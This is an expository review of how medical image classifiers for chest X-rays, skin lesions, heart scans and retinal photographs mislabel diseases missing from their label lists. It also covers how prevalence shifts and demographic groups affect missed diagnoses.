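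This drift would favour the default label in medicine. In ChestX-ray8, 77% of images counted as normal, so a classifier trained on that mix to choose a single label would drift towards "normal, 77%" on an image it could not interpret. Separate detectors for each finding would also favour the default. For a finding present in 5% of the training images, the detector would drift towards 5%, a score of about −3, and the patient would get "No finding".

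Kang and colleagues did not test this prediction. They mostly showed networks altered versions of familiar things, such as rotated digits and sketches of objects, and did not study new classes. They found exceptions to the pattern, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network. The digit classifier's confidence when shown random noise is also hard to reconcile with the pattern.

A classifier can give an unfamiliar case a broad label even when that label is not common. Suppose a patient in the Leeds program has two findings. Each occurs in 10% of past patients with non-specific pain, a mixed group with many different causes, but in only 2% of those with appendicitis, whose symptoms are more alike. Although both findings are uncommon in either group, together they favour non-specific pain by 25 to 1, before the program accounts for how common each diagnosis is. This may be why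 the Navy's version gave non-specific pain such a high probability in the sailors with a bleeding ulcer and ulcerative colitis.

A trained "No finding" class can be broad in the same way. Developers could instead train an "other" class on known diseases they do not want to name. Bendale and Boult accept that this can work for known diseases, but point out that nobody can collect examples of every unknown one. Entrants in a 2019 skin image challenge had to recognise an "unknown" class for which the organisers had supplied no training images.

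### Do networks notice anything new?

A network's second-to-last layer represents the image as a long list of numbers called features. Each measures how strongly a pattern learned in training appears in the image, and the score for each label is a weighted sum of them. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that new objects get low scores mainly because familiar features are missing, rather than because the network has detected new ones. If this is right, even a disease with an obvious visible sign, such as a crescent of gas, may not produce an unusual response in the network.

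The evidence comes from everyday photographs. The researchers trained one network on six kinds of object, then added four new kinds to the test. On average, images of the known objects strongly activated about ten features, and images of the new ones about six. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, and blurred the objects to find which features depended on them rather than on the background. They then showed it seven new kinds, including cats and buses. Nearly all the variation in how unfamiliar the new images appeared came from features that normally raise the score of a known object. In the image with the lowest top score, the weakness of these features accounted for a fall of 6.2, and the other features that responded to the object accounted for only 1.3.

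Missing features can be a sign that a photograph shows an unfamiliar object. They are much less useful in a classifier that has a label for healthy patients, because a normal chest X-ray also lacks the features of every listed disease. If a network has no feature that responds to gas under the diaphragm, it has little basis for distinguishing the X-ray of the woman with the perforated bowel from a healthy patient's. Dietterich and Guyer did not study such classifiers, but their account fits the errors that Shi and colleagues describe.

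*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to give a familiar name, with high confidence, to new categories that look very much like known ones. An unlisted disease that resembles a listed one can be mislabeled this way. If the familiar name is that of a disease, the label can at least raise an alarm.

One system did much better on tuberculosis than on COVID-19, though it had not been trained to detect either. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports ranking scores of 0.95 and 0.97 on two collections of tuberculosis X-rays, but 0.68 and 0.65 on two collections from COVID-19 patients. The difference may arise because tuberculosis often leaves shadows and scars like those of other lung diseases, whereas many people with COVID-19 have a normal-looking X-ray. The published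 figures imply that, at a setting that favoured catching disease, the system called about 10% of the tuberculosis patients in the first collection normal, and about 2% in the second. The COVID-19 scores may understate how well the system worked, because some patients without COVID-19 probably had other abnormalities, and flagging those would have lowered the scores.

Dietterich and Guyer also warn that a classifier can miss a new object beside a familiar one, because the familiar one keeps the top score high. A patient with both pneumonia and free gas in the abdomen might therefore be flagged for the pneumonia alone. The model in *CheXseen* that had no training on the six extra conditions had an almost perfect score of 0.997 at separating healthy patients from those with both a listed and an unlisted disease. However, it would not name the unlisted disease.

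Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) tried to measure the new features directly in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*. Their detector measures how much of an image the network's features fail to account for, and adds this to the usual measure of missing familiar features. On difficult tests, it missed up to 40% fewer anomalies than the best earlier method. This supports the hypothesis, because the images contained useful evidence that the earlier method missed. The average improvement over eight datasets was smaller, with the ranking score rising from 0.938 to 0.953.

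A high score is weak evidence that an image shows something familiar. Enevoldsen and colleagues made calculated changes to images of new objects, raising their typical top score above the top scores of 99% of the original test images. Nobody is likely to alter a patient's X-ray this way, but the result shows that an image can activate familiar features without containing a familiar object.

### What the last layer suppresses

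*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the problem differently, with the "attenuation hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a network's features can respond to something unfamiliar, but the last layer then suppresses the response. Each label has its own weight for every feature. Training sets many of these weights close to zero, because a feature that helps identify one label is often irrelevant to another.

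Suppose a cloudy patch on an X-ray activates one feature with a strength of 3, and that feature's weight for pneumonia is 2. The patch therefore adds 6 to the pneumonia score. A strange crescent activates another feature with a strength of 5, but that feature's weight for pneumonia is only 0.02, so the crescent adds 0.1. The score is 6.1, almost what it would be without the crescent. Rabinowitz and colleagues add that a strong enough response can overcome a small weight and raise the score of the wrong label.

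They illustrate this with one label from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Images that belonged to the label had an average score of 8.96. The unknown images that the network most confidently gave the same label averaged 8.14, which is hard to distinguish from 8.96. The researchers then compared each image's features, before and after weighting, with the average for that label. On this measure, the images that belonged to the label scored 0.65 and the unknown images scored 0.37.

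Broader tests support the hypothesis more strongly in one older network than in two newer ones. If the last layer discards a lot of useful information, the features should work much better before weighting than after it. They did in the older network, where the unweighted features scored 0.681 and the weighted ones 0.365 on the same set of unknown images, using a scale that combines naming known objects with rejecting unknown ones. In the newer networks, the difference was no more than 0.002. Using both together gave the best results for all three networks on these images, but in the newer ones the gain over either alone was at most 0.01.

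*CheXseen* contains a similar comparison for X-rays. Shi and colleagues trained a second program to detect whether an image contained any of the six unlisted conditions. It scored an average of 0.873 when it used the features from the second-to-last layer, and 0.860 when it used the model's final answers. They suggest that the final layer discards information about unlisted diseases because that information does not help with the listed ones. The gap is small, and the second program learned from labelled examples of the six conditions, which a developer would not have for an unknown disease.

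The two hypotheses are partly compatible, since a network might lack a feature for one disease and suppress its response to another. They differ more on what happens before the last layer. Dietterich and Guyer found weaker features for new objects, and methods that measured an image's distance from the known classes did badly in their tests. Rabinowitz and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the strength of the features, but got useful information from comparing the features with class averages. Under either hypothesis, the top score alone is a poor guide to whether a disease is one of the known classes.

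### Four hearts with the wrong name

An unlisted disease does not always get a reassuring label. *Voxelwise atlas rating for computer assisted diagnosis* (Zuluaga, Burgos and colleagues, 2015) describes a program for heart scans that had no neural network or softmax but still had a fixed list of three answers. One was "normal", and the other two were operations for babies born with the two main arteries of the heart swapped. An arterial switch moves the arteries to their usual positions, and an atrial switch redirects the blood inside the heart.

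The program compared each patient's scan with 20 reference scans for each possible diagnosis. At every point in the heart, it found the seven reference scans that matched best. If at least five of them shared a diagnosis, that diagnosis received a vote. Otherwise, the point did not count. The program chose the diagnosis with the most votes. Points without a clear majority might have revealed a poor match, but the program excluded them before calculating the percentages, much as softmax discards the total.

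When the researchers tested each of the 60 scans against the others, the program classified 57 correctly. They then gave it scans from four patients with tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect that was not on its list. It labelled all four "arterial switch". The label was wrong, but the program had still flagged every patient as abnormal, and a doctor who checked the history would have had reason to question the label.

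The program had also mislabeled three of the 60 scans, two atrial switches and one normal heart, all as "arterial switch". This may be because an arterial switch leaves a heart with its arteries in nearly normal positions but an altered shape, so these hearts share something with both other groups. The program's "normal" class was narrow. It consisted of 20 healthy hearts and was not a catch-all for scans that matched neither operation.

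The votes for the four patients were almost evenly split, which Zuluaga and colleagues interpret as uncertainty. They suggest reporting the split along with the diagnosis. But the votes could also be close for a listed condition, especially if the scan was noisy, and four patients are too few to show how well the split would work as a warning.

The result might have been worse if the groups of reference scans had been unequal in size. With ten scans in each group, the program was right 91.3% of the time. When the researchers kept ten scans for the patient's true condition but used 15 to 19 for each of the others, accuracy fell to 10% or less because most of the votes went to the larger groups. They did not repeat the tetralogy test with unequal groups. Hospitals usually have far more scans of normal hearts than of rare defects, and a program that used all of them might have called the same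 four patients normal.

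## How often do image classifiers mislabel diseases they were not trained on?

Four heart scans are too few to give an error rate. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public archive of skin images, held a much larger test in 2019, a competition for classifiers. Combalia, Codella and colleagues analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022).

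### The 2019 skin image challenge

Entrants received 25,331 magnified photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona. Melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are cancers. Actinic keratosis is a patch of sun damage that can turn into cancer. The other four, which include ordinary moles, are harmless.

The 8,238 test images showed the same eight kinds of lesion and some unlisted conditions, mostly scars and inflammatory diseases. ISIC (2019) told entrants in advance that the test would include unlisted conditions and gave them a ninth label for these, "None of the others". Unlike the Leeds program, the classifiers could therefore report that a condition was not on their list.

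The 64 teams made almost no use of the ninth label, "None of the others". The median entry recognised 1% of the unlisted conditions. The overall winner recognised 1.6%, although its developers had collected extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to train that class. The 25 best entries averaged 11%, which is what random guessing among nine labels would achieve. The label was also weak evidence that a condition was unlisted, because those 25 entries gave it to 8% of the squamous cell carcinomas, which were on the list.

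The scoring may explain part of this. ISIC ranked entries by their average accuracy over the nine categories, so a team that ignored the ninth label could still score up to 89%. The winner scored 63.6%, and its developers had far more to gain from improving on the eight listed lesions than on the ninth label.

Combalia and colleagues also published the labels that the unlisted conditions received instead. The table groups these labels by how a doctor would react to them and again shows averages over the 25 best entries.

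| Unlisted condition | Labelled a cancer | Labelled actinic keratosis | Labelled a harmless lesion | "None of the others" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | 57% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Normal variations in skin colour | 53% | 7% | 28% | 12% |
| Inflammatory diseases, such as eczema | 48% | 19% | 23% | 10% |
| Benign growths | 39% | 13% | 36% | 11% |
| Infections | 30% | 7% | 49% | 14% |
| All unlisted conditions | 47% | 15% | 27% | 11% |

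Most of the wrong labels were alarming. Basal cell carcinoma alone accounted for 32% of the answers, probably because it is pink, as were most of the unlisted conditions. Combalia and colleagues worried mainly about unnecessary biopsies and frightened patients. Those are real harms, but a biopsy would usually also show that the patient did not have cancer.

By contrast, about half of the infections, the clearest examples of treatable disease in the table, were labeled as harmless lesions. A doctor who accepted the label "mole" or "benign keratosis" would have no reason to prescribe anything. Nearly a quarter of the inflammatory diseases, many of which are also treatable, were labeled as harmless lesions too.

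None of the five groups contained a cancer outside the eight listed lesions, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, which is rare and grows fast. The challenge therefore cannot show how often a classifier would label such a tumour benign, which is the error a patient would most want to know about.

Eighteen dermatologists also sorted some of the test images into the nine categories. They recognised 26% of the unlisted conditions, while the algorithms recognised 6%. That is a poor result for experts, although in a clinic they could have asked how a scar got there or whether a rash itched. The best algorithms did better than the dermatologists on most of the listed lesions. The top three entries identified 91% of basal cell carcinomas and 76% of moles, compared with 70% and 56% for the dermatologists. A hospital that tested these classifiers only on listed lesions would have concluded that they were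 better than its specialists.

These figures describe classifiers from 2019, but they still show what happened when developers knew to expect unfamiliar cases and had a label ready for them.

### Software that sets aside normal chest X-rays

The skin classifiers had no label for healthy skin, so the most reassuring label they could give was the name of a harmless lesion. Chest X-ray software can label an entire X-ray normal. Some hospitals would like to save work by having the software set aside the X-rays it labels normal, so that radiologists don't need to report them.

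Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, tried this with a commercial product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, which scores each X-ray from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities. One is free gas under the diaphragm, so this product might have caught the perforated bowel that the four-finding system missed. The product has no "normal" label, so the researchers created one with a fallback rule. They subtracted the highest of the ten scores from 100 and called the X-ray normal if the result was above a threshold.

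They applied the rule to 1,670 X-rays taken at two Dutch hospitals over two weeks in 2016. Three chest radiologists sorted the same X-rays into five categories. Old spinal wear, for example, counted as clinically irrelevant, an enlarged heart as relevant, fluid around the lung as urgent and a collapsed lung as critical. The researchers tried two thresholds, a cautious one of their own and the one the manufacturer recommends.

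| Radiologists' verdict | X-rays | Called normal at the cautious setting | Called normal at the recommended setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 479 | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant finding | 332 | 45 | 202 |
| Relevant finding | 339 | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding | 501 | 4 | 28 |
| Critical finding | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,670 | 314 | 753 |

The software called 60 abnormal X-rays normal at the cautious setting and 311 at the recommended setting. Most of these errors concerned findings that did not matter. The software missed 0.8% of urgent and critical findings at the cautious setting and 5.4% at the recommended one.

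The setting that saves radiologists more work also misses more disease. The cautious setting would have spared the radiologists 15% of their chest X-rays, and the recommended setting 36%. The recommended setting sets aside 439 more films than the cautious one. Of these, 188 were normal, 157 had irrelevant findings, 70 had relevant findings and 24 had urgent findings. The radiologists would have missed about one urgent finding for every 18 extra films they did not read.

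The manufacturer designed the product to point out abnormalities, not to identify normal X-rays. At the recommended setting it raises a false alarm on 37 of the 479 normal films, compared with 225 at the cautious setting. The recommended setting is sensible if a radiologist looks at every film, but risky if a hospital treats the absence of an alarm as a diagnosis. Schalekamp and colleagues favour a cautious setting and note that the product has no European certification for identifying normal X-rays.

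Some of the errors came from listed diseases and some from unlisted ones. The two are hard to separate, as the four urgent findings that the software missed at the cautious setting show. One was a small nodule that CT scans showed to be a lymph node, another was a suspected scar from old tuberculosis, and a third was a small cloudy patch that no CT scan had confirmed. The fourth was a mass at the root of the lung, which a CT scan confirmed and all three radiologists had called urgent. The software detects widening of the central chest only in its upper part, and Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that this may be why it missed the mass.

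The radiologists' urgent category also included rib fractures and bone lesions, which the product does not score. The study does not report a separate miss rate for patients whose only abnormality was unlisted. That rate could be well above 5.4%, because many patients have several findings and a single listed one is enough to send the film to a radiologist. A patient with only a bone lesion has no listed finding to prompt that review.

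Radiologists also miss abnormalities. In a study by Plesner and colleagues, which Schalekamp and colleagues compare with their own results, radiologists had originally reported 93.5% of critical abnormalities. The software in that study, which was not Lunit's, detected 99.9% of significant abnormalities but recognised only 28% of the normal films, compared with 53% for Lunit's product at the cautious setting. A fair comparison would test radiologists and software on the same films and count diseases outside the software's labels separately, since a radiologist can report a bone lesion without needing a predefined label for it.

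### Eye screening and the other eye diseases

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight. Clinics therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and software can now grade the photographs. The same photographs can show glaucoma (which damages the optic nerve), macular degeneration (which destroys central vision), or a blocked vein. If diabetic retinopathy is the only target condition, these are all unlisted diseases.

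Diseases other than diabetic retinopathy are common enough in eye screening to matter. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* (2020), a study of American safety-net clinics, reported findings not specific to diabetes in 11.5% of 10,540 usable examinations, most often possible macular degeneration (5.0%) and signs of glaucoma (2.5%). In *Eye and Systemic Disease Management Changes After Teleophthalmology Screening in Primary Care* (2025), 80 of 200 patients had an eye disease that called for referral. Only seven had diabetic retinopathy severe enough for referral, so at least 73 needed a specialist for another reason.

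*Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2026) describes an extreme case from a shelter in São Paulo. A specialist found no diabetic retinopathy in the 54 eyes that could be graded, but 48 of them had some other abnormality, such as suspected glaucoma or scarring. A program that detected diabetic retinopathy perfectly would have given all 54 a negative result.

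These are background rates, not software errors. To measure the errors, researchers would have to look for every other eye disease in patients with a negative result. Two studies of negative results looked for diabetic retinopathy instead.

*Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,141 patients in Lausanne whose photographs were analyzed by a program called IDx-DR. The program gave 795 of them a negative result, and two retinal specialists who graded the same images found no diabetic retinopathy in any of the 795. The researchers concluded that clinicians can "fully trust" negative results. Their evidence supports this for diabetic retinopathy in a group with very little advanced disease. It does not show that a negative result means the eye is healthy, because the specialists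 graded only diabetic retinopathy and the clinic had excluded people with known retinal disease.

Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues studied 1,051 patients at a hospital in northern Italy for *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026). Their program, DAIRET, labelled 780 of them "not suspected". None of the 780 had retinopathy serious enough for referral, although 75 had a mild form. The program also raised 161 false alarms, and the researchers checked the ophthalmologist's reports to find out why. In 35 of these patients, the report mentioned another abnormality of the retina or optic nerve that might itself need attention.

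Vassallo and colleagues did not publish the same count for the 780 negatives. If other findings were as common as in the American clinics, roughly 90 of these patients would have had one, but this is a guess. They also did not grade swelling of the macula, the centre of the retina, because ordinary photographs cannot show it reliably. The swelling is a treatable complication of diabetes, so even a patient with a diabetic eye disease could have received a correct "not suspected" result.

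Programs sometimes flag an eye disease they have no label for by reporting a different one. Martin, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Ocular biomarkers*, ran three programs on photographs of 406 people at a clinic for high blood pressure in Perth, Australia. At least one program reported diabetic retinopathy in 29 people who did not have diabetes. Two retinal specialists found that 28 of the 29 had an abnormality that called for treatment or a change in lifestyle, most often damage from high blood pressure. Five had a blocked retinal vein.

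The program with one target condition raised 24 of these alarms, the one with two targets raised 13, and the one with three raised 8. Martin and colleagues suggest that a program with less training in telling diseases apart may react to a wider range of abnormalities. This is plausible, but the three programs came from different developers and differ in many other ways. The single-target program may instead have had a low threshold, since in an earlier test it flagged 17 of 193 images to find two true cases. The study also cannot show how many people with an unlisted disease got a negative result, because the specialists did not grade the 251 images that all three programs had passed as negative.

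A smaller study at a cancer hospital in New Delhi counted both wrong labels and missed disease. In *AI in the Shadows*, Das, Chawla and colleagues (2025) photographed the eyes of 98 cancer patients and ran the images through Medios AI, a program for diabetic retinopathy, macular degeneration and glaucoma. The program labelled all eight patients who had bleeding and other retinal damage from leukaemia as having diabetic retinopathy. Five other patients had optic atrophy, a pale and damaged optic nerve that can be a sign of a tumour pressing on it, and the program flagged none of them.

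The "diabetic retinopathy" label would at least have sent the eight leukaemia patients to an eye doctor, and their hospital already knew they had leukaemia. But in someone with both diabetes and undiagnosed leukaemia, the label would be a very believable explanation for the bleeding, and a busy clinic might look no further. The program did not flag the five patients with optic atrophy, so its result gave no reason to examine the optic nerve. Thirteen patients from one specialised clinic do not give an error rate for ordinary screening, but Das and colleagues show that the same program can make both kinds of error.

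Not every missed finding is a serious loss. In New Zealand, *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy* (2022) names the failure to identify glaucoma and macular degeneration reliably as the program's main limitation. It also cites an analysis of Auckland's screening records, which found only three non-diabetic conditions worth looking for systematically: severe damage from high blood pressure, blocked retinal veins and macular degeneration. THEIA would probably flag many of these as diabetic disease because they can make the retina bleed or leak, as it did for three patients with a blocked vein. It could still miss early glaucoma, which may cause neither bleeding nor leakage.

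### What newer eye systems do

Software that screens only for diabetic retinopathy remains in wide use. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) lists three systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, including LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR. Digital Diagnostics warns on its *LumineticsCore* page that the product does not replace a full eye exam and that patients with blurry vision should see an eye doctor right away. The warning is accurate, but early glaucoma usually causes no symptoms that would prompt a patient to see a doctor.

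Retinal Physician also describes a comparison of eight systems on more than 200,000 screening visits in England. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of the most advanced diabetic retinopathy. If England used the best of them for the first reading, about 77% of screenings would no longer need a human grader. This would save graders a great deal of time, but most patients' photographs would go unseen by a person who might have noticed something other than diabetic retinopathy.

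Other developers' classifiers cover more diseases. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested software on diabetic retinopathy, macular degeneration and blocked retinal veins. UPRETINA, the system in *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), covers diabetic retinopathy, macular degeneration, glaucoma damage, naevi (pigmented spots) and epiretinal membrane (a thin layer of scar tissue on the retina). It detected 94.9% of the cases of macular degeneration, a disease for which a diabetes-only program has no label.

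A classifier that covers more diseases can change what happens to patients. In *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021) used a program that checked for three diseases at Australian clinics and referred 28 of 236 participants because of new findings. Four of the referrals were for suspected glaucoma and one was for macular degeneration. Another four came from a simple eyesight test, which doesn't depend on a list of diseases.

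A program can still miss many cases of a disease that is on its list of diagnoses. *Validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence–based diagnostic system for holistic maculopathy screening* (2022) describes a multi-disease system that detected 93.8% of macular degeneration but only 53.6% of glaucoma damage. A doctor who knew that glaucoma was on the list might trust a negative result more, even though the program missed nearly half of the cases.

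### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The four studies that counted wrong labels most directly gave very different results.

| Study | Cases covered | Reassuring label | Alarming label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combalia and colleagues | Images of unlisted skin conditions | 27% | 62%, including actinic keratosis |
| Schalekamp and colleagues | 520 X-rays with urgent or critical findings, listed or not | 0.8% or 5.4%, depending on the setting | The rest, not always for the right reason |
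| Das and colleagues | 13 patients with leukaemic damage or optic atrophy | 5 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Martin and colleagues | 29 people without diabetes whom a program had flagged | None, because of how the researchers chose the cases | All 29, of whom 28 had another abnormality |

The direction of the error is easier to explain than its size, because it mostly depends on whether the condition resembles a disease the classifier was trained to detect. Pink scars look like basal cell carcinoma and leukaemic bleeding looks like diabetic bleeding, so classifiers tended to flag both. Optic atrophy resembles none of its classifier's three target diseases, and the classifier missed it.

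An average of these percentages would have no clear meaning because the studies counted different cases. Combalia and colleagues examined which labels patients with an unlisted condition received. Martin and colleagues examined only cases that the software flagged, which excluded patients with a reassuring label. The chest study counted both unlisted diseases and listed ones that the software should have found. The available labels also differed. Three of the eight lesion types the skin classifier could choose were cancers, whereas the chest software called a film normal whenever all ten scores were low.

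Even a single study's rate depends on its mix of diseases. Suppose a clinic's unlisted skin conditions were 80% scars and 20% infections. At the rates in the skin challenge, the classifiers would diagnose about 21% of these patients with a harmless lesion. With 80% infections and 20% scars, the figure would be 42%, using the same classifiers and label set.

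## What happens when the patients differ from those in the training data?

A classifier's errors also depend on who the patients are, even when every disease is on its list. In a new group of patients, a disease may look different, so the classifier detects a smaller share of those who have it. Or the disease may look the same but be more common, so a larger share of the patients with a negative result are ill, even though the classifier misses the same share of cases. Either change may have contributed to the Leeds program's fall from 92% accuracy to about 60% at other hospitals.

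### When the disease is more common

Suppose a classifier for one treatable disease has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Clinic where 2% are ill | Clinic where 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 20 | 200 |
| Ill patients with a negative result | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy patients with a negative result | 882 | 720 |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 2 of 884, or 0.2% | 20 of 740, or 2.7% |

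The classifier misses one ill patient in ten at both clinics, but a negative result at the second is about 12 times as likely to be wrong. If *f* is the share of patients who are ill, the general rule is:

P(ill | negative) = (1 − sensitivity) × *f* / [(1 − sensitivity) × *f* + specificity × (1 − *f*)]

If the software reports probabilities, a hospital can apply a standard correction. It multiplies each label's probability by the label's frequency among its own patients, divides by the frequency in the training data, and scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose another classifier was trained on data in which 2% of patients had the disease, and it prints a positive result above 50%. It gives a patient a 10% probability, so the result is negative. At a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the 10% becomes 0.10 × 20/2, or 1.00, and the 90% for "healthy" becomes 0.90 × 80/98, or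 0.73. After scaling, the patient's probability of disease is 58%. The same calculation gave the 28% in Humpherys and Jones's breast-imaging example.

With only two labels, the correction doesn't change how patients rank by risk. The clinic could therefore get the same results by lowering the threshold from 50% to about 7.5%, which would also cause more false alarms.

The correction assumes that the original probabilities were accurate and that the hospital knows how common the disease is among its patients. It also assumes that patients with the disease look the same in the training data and at the hospital, and that patients without it do too. Unlisted diseases can break this last assumption. The classifier's "healthy" group includes patients with these diseases, so if they become more common, the group changes in a way the correction can't account for.

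### When the same disease looks different

Several teams had noticed that chest X-ray classifiers recognised some diseases better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. For collapsed lung, *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the difference came from the chest drains that had misled earlier classifiers. In one collection, 49.5% of the men with a collapsed lung had a drain, against 42.8% of the women. In the Stanford collection, these shares were almost equal, but men without a collapsed lung had a drain more often than women without one (23.0% against 14.7%). When the researchers balanced the Stanford test patients so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer significant.

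If a hospital attributed the difference to anatomy, it might collect more X-rays of women, but the classifier would still rely on drains. The patients most at risk would still be men and women who had not yet been treated.

Equipment settings can have a similar effect. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of software that looks for nodules, small round spots in the lung, on CT scans of 12- to 18-year-olds. The software found 39% of the nodules in scans with 1 mm slices and 26% in scans with 3 mm slices.

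### Who wrongly gets "No finding"

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) is the best-known study of how these errors differ between groups of patients. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues used three American collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health (112,120). They trained a network on each collection, and another on all three, to predict the disease labels and "No finding". They then compared each group's underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients who wrongly received "No finding".

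In Boston, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. At Stanford, women and patients aged 20 to 40 had the highest rates. In the National Institutes of Health data, by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the estimate for the oldest group was based on very few images.

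*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, on the Boston collection. Among women with some abnormality, the share wrongly labeled "No finding" was about 20 percentage points higher at ages 18 to 40 than over 80.

A group with a high underdiagnosis rate can still have more reliable negative results than other groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that a "No finding" label was wrong less often for young people than for old people, and less often for women than for men. This reverses the ranking by underdiagnosis rate because disease is more common in some groups than in others. Suppose a system with a specificity of 90% misses 30% of ill young patients and 10% of ill old ones. If 10% of the young and 60% of the old are ill, a "No finding"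 label is wrong for 3.6% of the young patients who get it and 14.3% of the old. A doctor reading a single "No finding" result needs these last two percentages, but the miss rates matter to ill patients, because the young ones are three times as likely as the old to go home without treatment.

### The dispute over what caused the gaps

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied that the study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could not show whether the classifiers were biased, because the groups differed in age and in how often they were ill. At Stanford, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. If a classifier learns that young patients' chests are usually healthier, it will tend to give them higher "No finding" scores. With a single threshold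 for everyone, it will then miss more disease in young patients and raise fewer false alarms, which is the pattern in the original study. Bernhardt and colleagues think such differences can be corrected by reweighting the training data or adjusting the thresholds.

Wrong labels are harder to correct. Suppose doctors overlook disease in 20 of every 100 ill patients from one group and report their X-rays as normal. A classifier that detects the disease in those 20 patients will be marked wrong on all of them, while one that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistake will be marked right. Because the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images, their labels would contain the same mistakes, and an unfair classifier could look fair. Bernhardt and colleagues think the only effective remedy may be to have experts relabel the images.

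Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that the labels might carry doctors' biases, and saw this as a further danger because a classifier could amplify them. They also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if a disease is less common in one group, because the patients a classifier misses are still disadvantaged. This is a good reason to measure the gaps, but it does not establish their cause, which a hospital needs to know to decide whether to move a threshold or relabel its images.

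Another letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), made a related objection, and *Nature Medicine* published a reply to both critiques the same year. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of the question on a larger scale. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, they built 117 chest X-ray models and compared racial groups within the Boston hospital and within Stanford. No model differed significantly between the groups in how well it ranked ill patients above healthy ones. But at the shared threshold, the false alarm rate differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. Training on equal numbers of images from each racial group did not remove the difference.

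In Boston, groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease. Among patients under 40, the typical model detected a finding in 50% of the X-rays that showed it for Hispanic patients and 70% for white patients, with false alarm rates of 13% and 28% respectively. These figures are uncertain because the groups were small and no racial difference in sensitivity was statistically significant within either hospital. The tests could also have missed modest differences in ranking.

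These results support the critics on two points. Much of the racial gap seems to arise at the threshold, and most of the differences between insurance groups disappeared when the researchers compared patients of similar age. But more than half of the models also ranked patients less accurately in some age groups than in others, which a new threshold cannot fix. The labels came from the hospitals' own reports, so the experiment could not detect disease that the doctors had overlooked.

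Moving the threshold also has drawbacks. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) lowered the thresholds for 13 rare findings in the Boston data without retraining their model. The share of these findings that the model missed fell from 87% to 74%, and in the worst-affected racial group from 95% to 88%. But alerts for rare findings tripled, from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list further problems with setting separate thresholds for each group: the software would need data on each patient's race, people do not always report their race consistently, and small groups provide too few cases to set a threshold reliably.

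### Adult software on children

Few developers make radiology software for children, so hospitals may be tempted to use adult software on them. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the product from the Dutch study of normal X-rays, on 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. The software is approved in Europe only for patients aged 14 and over. Radiologists found at least one of seven relevant conditions in 200 of the children, and the software, at its adult setting, flagged 175 of them. It missed the other 25, so about one in 26 of its 649 negative results was wrong.

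The software raised many more false alarms in children under seven than in older ones, perhaps because it mistook the thymus, a gland that is large in early childhood, for an enlarged heart or a mass. It missed a similar share of ill children in both groups, with a sensitivity of 88% in the younger group and 86% in the older. But 5.9% of negative results were wrong in the younger group, compared with 2.2% in the older. Nearly all of this difference arose because more of the younger children were ill, about 28% compared with 13% of the older ones, judging by the published figures.

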